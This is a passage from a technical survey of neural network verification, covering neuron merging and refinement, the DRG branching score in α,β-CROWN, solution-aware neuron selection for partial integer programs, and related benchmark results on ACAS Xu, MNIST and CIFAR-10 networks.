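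They tested the method with the solver Marabou on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about the networks' advice, merging raised the number solved from 35 to 58. On 900 robustness queries, it lowered the number solved from 893 to 805, but the median time on queries solved both with and without merging fell from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds.

In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) at most double the network's size before merging neurons. They can also freeze a neuron, replacing it with a constant equal to its upper or lower bound. To refine the network, they reverse the merge or freeze that changed the neuron values most at the counterexample, and repeat this until the counterexample disappears. Some merges depend on others, which limits the order in which they can reverse the steps, so they keep a graph of these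 dependencies.

On 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries with a perturbation of 0.04, Liu and colleagues' verifier solved 886, while two versions of the tool by Elboher and colleagues solved 327 and 233. Its average time was 169 seconds, compared with 2,742 and 3,035 for the other two. All three used Marabou as the solver, but Liu and colleagues changed the preprocessing, the merging and the refinement rule together, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change.

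Afzal included the tool by Elboher and colleagues in the tests on 8,496 MNIST queries. The tool solved 1,624, far fewer than any other verifier, but these included 387 that neither marking variant could solve. Its success rate stayed about the same as the perturbation grew from 0.005 to 0.05, while the other verifiers' rates generally fell.

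## Scores taken at the point where the proof fails

Marking has to run a mixed-integer solver, often several times per round. A verifier based on back-substitution can get similar information with far less computation. When its bound on the margin is too low, it already has an input at which the bound is lowest, and it can calculate each neuron's error there. Li and colleagues' method, DRG-BaB, uses these errors to choose the next split in branch and bound. It runs inside α,β-CROWN and is named after its score, the directional relaxation gap (DRG).

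### The lowest corner of the bound

For each subproblem, back-substitution produces a linear lower bound on the margin, L(x) = w · x + c. A linear function on a box is lowest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one:

xₖ = lower end of its range if wₖ ≥ 0, upper end if wₖ < 0.

This corner is the witness. If it is not a real counterexample, the verifier scores the unstable neurons and splits the one with the highest score.

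Li and colleagues considered two other sources of a witness. A linear-programming solver would find the exact minimum of the relaxed margin, but too slowly for a verifier that runs on a GPU. A gradient-based attack on the real network is faster, but when it fails, it returns an input that does not violate the property, even in the relaxed network. The corner takes almost no extra work because back-substitution has already computed w.

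The formula uses only the input box, so the corner can violate a split condition. Suppose the verifier splits x₄₂ in the four-ReLU network and bounds the case x₃₂ ≥ 0 without using that condition. The bound is still lowest at (1, −1), where x₃₂ = −1, so the witness lies outside the subproblem. β-CROWN's multipliers incorporate the condition into w, but the corner can still violate it.

### The directional gap

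Let z be a neuron's pre-activation when the real network runs on the witness. The neuron's score is

|A| · (upper line at z − ReLU(z)) if A < 0, and 0 otherwise.

This score is the neuron's share of the error in the accounting identity, except that it omits shares from lower lines. Li and colleagues omit these because α-CROWN can adjust the lower slope by itself, whereas the pre-activation bounds fix the upper line. FSB's shortlist uses nearly the same product, but with the largest gap on the interval instead of the gap at the witness.

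In Li and colleagues' example, two neurons have the same output coefficient. The first has the interval [−2, 18], so its upper line is 0.9z + 1.8. At z = 8 the line gives 9, which is a gap of 1. The second has the interval [−4, 4] and the upper line 0.5z + 2, and at z = 0 its gap is 2. The second neuron therefore gets twice the score, although its interval is less than half as wide. (The paper sets both output weights to 1, but the score would count neither neuron unless its coefficient were negative.)

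The example shows that width can mislead, but a verifier can avoid this error without a witness. The largest gaps of the two neurons are 1.8 and 2, so a score based on the largest gap also ranks the second neuron higher. If the second neuron's pre-activation at the witness were 3, its gap there would be only 0.5, and the score taken at the witness would rank the first neuron higher instead.

A witness can also help where trial splits fail. In the earlier example, with margin 2 + 2x₁ − 2ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂), splitting either neuron alone leaves the bound at −2, so strong branching scores both neurons zero. The linear bound is −2 everywhere, so every wₖ is zero and the formula returns the corner (−1, −1). At that corner, the first neuron has a pre-activation of 0, a gap of 1 and a score of 2, while the second scores 0. After the verifier splits the first neuron, the bound is lowest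 at (1, −1) in one case and at (−1, 1) in the other. The second neuron scores 2 at both corners, and splitting it completes the proof with four subproblems.

### Two witnesses in the four-ReLU network

The table gives the shares and scores in the four-ReLU network at two inputs, with DeepPoly's original lines.

| Neuron | Share at (1, −1) | DRG score at (1, −1) | Share at (0.5, −0.3) | DRG score at (0.5, −0.3) |
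|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x₂₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| x₄₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄₂ | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The corner that minimises the bound is (1, −1). The only error there comes from the lower line at x₄₂, which the DRG score does not include, so all four neurons score zero. This does not matter if the verifier optimises its slopes, because setting the slope at x₄₂ to 0 proves the property without any split. With fixed slopes, the DRG score would not show which neuron to split, but the full share identifies the right one.

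The input (0.5, −0.3) comes from the spurious counterexample in the marking example. The shares at this input add up to 1.4, the distance between the linear bound of −1.4 and the true margin of 0. Both the full share and the DRG score rank x₂₁ first, yet splitting x₂₁ leaves a bound of −2 in one of the two cases. Marking selected x₄₂ at this input because it tests which differences from the real run are needed for the violation, regardless of their size.

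The ranking therefore depends on the input at which the verifier measures the errors, on which errors it can repair without splitting, and on the choice of lines, since the lines determine w. With zonotope lines, this network's bound is lowest at the corner (−1, −1).

### Lower-line errors that remain after optimisation

Optimising the slopes raises the lowest value of the bound, but it does not remove the lower-line error at every input. A large error can remain at the witness even though splitting that neuron would gain nothing. For example, let x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1] and t in [−1, 1], and let the margin be

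1 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2ReLU(t) − t.

The first three terms equal 1 − max(x₁, x₂) and the last two equal |t|, so the margin is never negative. With the upper line at the first ReLU and lower slope α at the second, back-substitution gives

margin ≥ ½ − ½x₁ − ½x₂ + (2α − 1)t.

The best slope, α = ½, gives a bound of −½ at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The coefficient of t is zero, so the formula sets t to −1. At that input, the lower line of the second ReLU gives −½, while the true output is 0. Multiplying this gap of ½ by the output coefficient of 2 gives the second ReLU a share of 1. The first ReLU has a gap of ½ and a share of ½.

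A score that counts both kinds of error would therefore select the second ReLU, and splitting it would leave the bound at −½ in both cases, because t can still be 0. The DRG score selects the first ReLU instead, and splitting it proves the property.

### Branch counts

Li and colleagues compared the DRG score with BaBSR and FSB inside α,β-CROWN. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the mean time per property.

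| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 6 (0), 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0), 8.5 s | 996 (0), 9.6 s | 651 (0), 8.4 s |

The reduction from an average of 1,699 branches to 8 on the Deep network comes from a small part of the test set. At least half of the 100 properties needed no more than one branch under either rule. A single property on which BaBSR used about 169,000 branches would account for the whole difference.

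On the Wide network, DRG has a slightly better median than BaBSR but a much worse mean, which Li and colleagues attribute to a few difficult outliers. Their other results support this. When they compared DRG with a variant of the score, DRG averaged only 227 branches on the Wide properties that both versions solved, so more than 99% of its branches on this network came from properties that at least one version failed to solve. DRG timed out on 4% of the Wide properties, BaBSR on 3% and FSB on 2%, so the means mostly reflect how each rule performed on a few very hard properties.

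FSB used the fewest branches on average on all four networks. It also had the lowest mean time on three of them, but its trial splits made it the slowest on Deep. DRG's median time was lower than FSB's on every network, so scoring at the witness saves time on the many easy properties, though trial splits still lead to better branching choices on the hard ones.

### Which parts of the score matter

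Li and colleagues replaced one part of the score at a time. The branch counts are again means, with medians in brackets.

| Sensitivity | Where the gap is measured | Branches, Deep | Branches, Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output coefficient A | witness | 8 (0) | 52,884 (4) |
| Gradient of the real network | witness | 310,939 (44) | 695,209 (984,787) |
| Output coefficient A | centre of the domain | 11 (0) | 79,847 (4) |
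| Output coefficient A | nowhere; intercept of the line instead | 11,385 (0) | 96,097 (3) |

Replacing A with the real network's gradient made the search much larger on both networks. This variant ignores every neuron that is inactive at the witness, because the gradient for such a neuron is zero there. This is the firmest result of the ablation, because the medians worsened as well as the means.

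The evidence for the witness itself is weaker. The intercept of the upper line equals the largest gap, so the last row is close to a test of the score that FSB uses in its shortlist. Measuring the gap at the witness, instead of using the largest gap, cut the mean number of branches by a factor of about 1,400 on Deep, but by less than half on Wide, where the median rose from 3 to 4. On Deep, measuring the gap at the centre worked almost as well, so it evidently helped to measure it at a particular point, but not necessarily the one where the proof failed. On Wide, measuring at the centre took about 50% more branches than measuring at the witness, and BaBSR's mean of 33,533 was lower than that of any version of the score.

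Another test compared the one-sided score with a symmetric version that also counts lower-line errors. On the properties that both versions solved, the symmetric score raised the mean number of branches from 9 to 976 on Deep, from 227 to 1,334 on Wide and from 578 to 43,855 on Base. By the paper's figures for each network, the one-sided score needed fewer branches on 124 properties, the same number on 167 and more on one. The "Total" row of the same table gives 63, 133 and 0, which are the sums for Wide and Deep alone. The paper's reported saving of 29.7% in overall running time also leaves out Base, and including it raises the saving to 56%.

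Ignoring lower lines therefore helps a verifier that optimises its slopes. Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with fixed slopes, which would test their explanation more directly. If optimisation is the reason, lower-line errors should be useful when the slopes are fixed, just as those errors are useful at x₄₂ in the four-ReLU network.

### Partial integer programs

A verifier can also use the point where the proof fails to choose which neurons to encode exactly. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) does this with partial mixed-integer programs, which give a few neurons a 0-or-1 variable and keep the triangle relaxation for the rest. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) had already defined this kind of partial relaxation for an arbitrary set of neurons.

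Liao and colleagues work through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, they choose a small set of earlier neurons to encode exactly, then solve optimisation programs to minimise and maximise the neuron's pre-activation. They use the resulting bounds in the programs for later layers. With K exact neurons, solving a program requires solving at most 2ᴷ linear programs, and the verifier can bound all the neurons in a layer in parallel. On the fully connected networks, K is 48 for the second hidden layer, falls to between 1 and 4 by the eighth, and is 14 to 17 for the outputs.

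Because each program encodes so few neurons exactly, the choice of neurons is crucial. One option is a global score, which Liao and colleagues adapted from the scoring formulas of BaBSR and FSB. It uses intervals and weights but no particular solution. To compute their own solution-aware score (SAS), they first solve one linear program with every ReLU relaxed, then measure the errors in its solution.

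Suppose the aim is to find an upper bound on the pre-activation of a target neuron t. In the solution, let a neuron b in the layer just before t have pre-activation z_b and output y_b, and let w_bt be the weight from b to t. Its score is

SAS(b) = w_bt · (y_b − ReLU(z_b)).

If w_bt is negative, the solver makes y_b as small as the triangle allows, which is ReLU(z_b), so the score is zero. If w_bt is positive, the solver moves y_b up to the upper line, and the score is the weight times the gap between that line and ReLU(z_b). This is the same product as the DRG score, measured at the solution of a linear program instead of at a corner of the input box.

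For a neuron a one layer further back, the score follows the correction forward in three steps.

1. Replacing a's output with its true value changes it by Δ_a = ReLU(z_a) − y_a, which is zero or negative.
2. The pre-activation of each b then changes by w_ab · Δ_a.
3. If w_bt is positive, b's output moves along its upper line, so it changes by the line's slope times w_ab · Δ_a. If w_bt is negative, b's output follows the ReLU itself and changes by ReLU(z_b + w_ab · Δ_a) − ReLU(z_b).

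The score of a is the resulting fall in t, which equals −Σ_b w_bt · Δb, where Δb is the change in b's output.

A global score can go wrong at the last step. Suppose a has the interval [−1, 1], b has the interval [−2, 2], all biases are zero, and w_ab = w_bt = −1. If the solution has z_a = 0 and y_a = ½, correcting a raises b's pre-activation by ½. When z_b = 1, b's output also rises by ½ and t falls by ½. When z_b = −1, b stays inactive and t does not change. The solution-aware score is ½ in the first case and 0 in the second, while the global score is ¼ in both.

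### What a zero score guarantees

Liao and colleagues prove that encoding one neuron exactly lowers the bound by no more than the neuron's SAS score. They take the solution of the linear program, correct the neuron's output and carry the change forward as in the steps above. The new values satisfy every constraint of the program in which that neuron is exact, so the maximum of that program, which is the new bound, is at least as high as the corrected value of t. If a neuron's score is zero, encoding only that neuron exactly doesn't change the bound.

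This also gives some theoretical support to the one-sided DRG score. With fixed pre-activation bounds, fully optimised slopes give the same bound as the linear program. If a smaller output from a neuron lowers the margin, the program's solution already uses that neuron's true output, so encoding the neuron exactly cannot improve the bound. Splitting it can still help by tightening the pre-activation bounds of later neurons, but neither score includes this effect.

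The guarantee covers one neuron at a time, so it does not justify discarding all the neurons that score zero. In the example where two neurons help only together, every input minimises the relaxed margin. If the solver returns (1, 1), the first neuron scores 2 and the second scores 0, but encoding only the first leaves the bound at −2. DRG-BaB finds the second neuron by computing a new witness after the split, whereas SAS ranks all the neurons from one solution.

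### How many exact neurons a bound needs

To compare the scores, Liao and colleagues bounded the neurons in the fourth layer of CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, and recorded the average interval width. On one image, SAS needed 10 exact neurons to match the width the global score reached with 22. An older rule by Huang and colleagues needed 24 to match what SAS achieved with 4.

The sixfold saving in the paper's abstract is measured against this older rule, which multiplies a neuron's interval width by the size of its weight and considers only the layer just before the target. Part of the saving may therefore come from choosing among more layers rather than from a better score. The global score is a fairer comparison, and the saving over it is about twofold, or threefold on a second image. The two scores were closer in running time, because many of the unnecessary neurons that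 the global score selects add little work for the solver.

Another test shows how widely the error is spread. It bounds the third layer of an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons each, using SAS to choose which neurons to treat exactly.

| Exact neurons | Average interval width | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373 |
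| 116 (all) | 0.90 | 3,300 |

The first 10 neurons achieve 45% of the reduction available from all 116, and the first 20 achieve 71%. A few neurons matter much more than the rest, but no small group accounts for all the lost precision. Encoding a few chosen neurons exactly works better than encoding all of them and stopping the solver early. At the seventh layer that Liao and colleagues bounded in this network, encoding six neurons exactly gave a width of 2.80 in 21 seconds, while the full encoding took 407 seconds to reach the same width.

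A score taken from one solution can become outdated during the search. Liao and colleagues tested two fixed branching orders on the same 50 exact neurons. The solver took 759 seconds with the order from SAS and 253 seconds with the order from the global score, and it reached the same final bound both times. They explain that the SAS ranking is accurate for only one branch of the search, whereas the global ranking is reasonable in all of them.

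Their complete verifier, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and then uses partial integer programs on the cases still undecided. The table gives the percentage of 100 images left undecided and the average time per image. Refined β-CROWN also uses integer programs to tighten hidden bounds before it starts branch and bound, but its programs encode every neuron exactly.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
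|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST 5 × 200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST 8 × 100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | – | 10% (402 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 20% (373 s) | – | 11% (417 s) |

On the four smaller networks, refined β-CROWN gets most of the same improvement without SAS, so most of the gain there must come from tighter hidden bounds. Selecting neurons matters more as the networks grow, because refined β-CROWN can encode only part of the deeper ones this way and cannot run on the last two.

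### Encoding more neurons never loosens the relaxation

A verifier can safely start from a partial encoding, in which some unstable neurons are exact and the rest are relaxed, and make more of them exact step by step. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* that encoding more of them exactly never allows a new assignment, because each ReLU's graph lies inside its relaxation. If a partial encoding allows no violation, the full encoding allows none either, and the verifier can stop there.

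The pair of neurons that help only together shows that the result does not guarantee progress. The result also applies only when the solver keeps all the constraints. CROWN does not do this when it switches lower lines, and Davis and colleagues ran into this problem in their trial splits.

Gokavarapu also gives a rule that always removes the current spurious counterexample. Each neuron has a residual |y − ReLU(z)|, where z is its pre-activation and y its output in the solver's assignment. Making any neuron with a non-zero residual exact rules out that assignment. At least one such neuron always exists, because otherwise the assignment would be a real run of the network and the violation would be genuine. Marking has a weaker guarantee, because it excludes a rebuilt run and sometimes leaves the solver's original assignment possible.

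Refining a neuron can remove one assignment without that neuron being the one that blocks the proof. In the solver's run of the four-ReLU network at (0.5, −0.3), the residuals are 0.6 at x₂₁, 0.2 at x₂₂, 0.4 at x₄₁ and 0.1 at x₄₂. All four neurons qualify, but the one whose exact encoding proves the property, x₄₂, has the smallest residual. Gokavarapu suggests choosing the neuron with the largest residual as one possible heuristic, but reports no experiments.

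Marabou's pseudo-impact rule also measures how far an assignment is from a real run. According to *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), the solver assigns each ReLU one of its two linear pieces and minimises the total deviation from the chosen pieces. When it tries switching a ReLU to the other piece, it records how much the minimum changes, and it later splits the ReLU with the largest estimated effect. It repeats this in every subproblem, updating the estimates as it goes. They are unreliable early in the search, so Marabou uses a fixed order for roughly the first three levels of splits.
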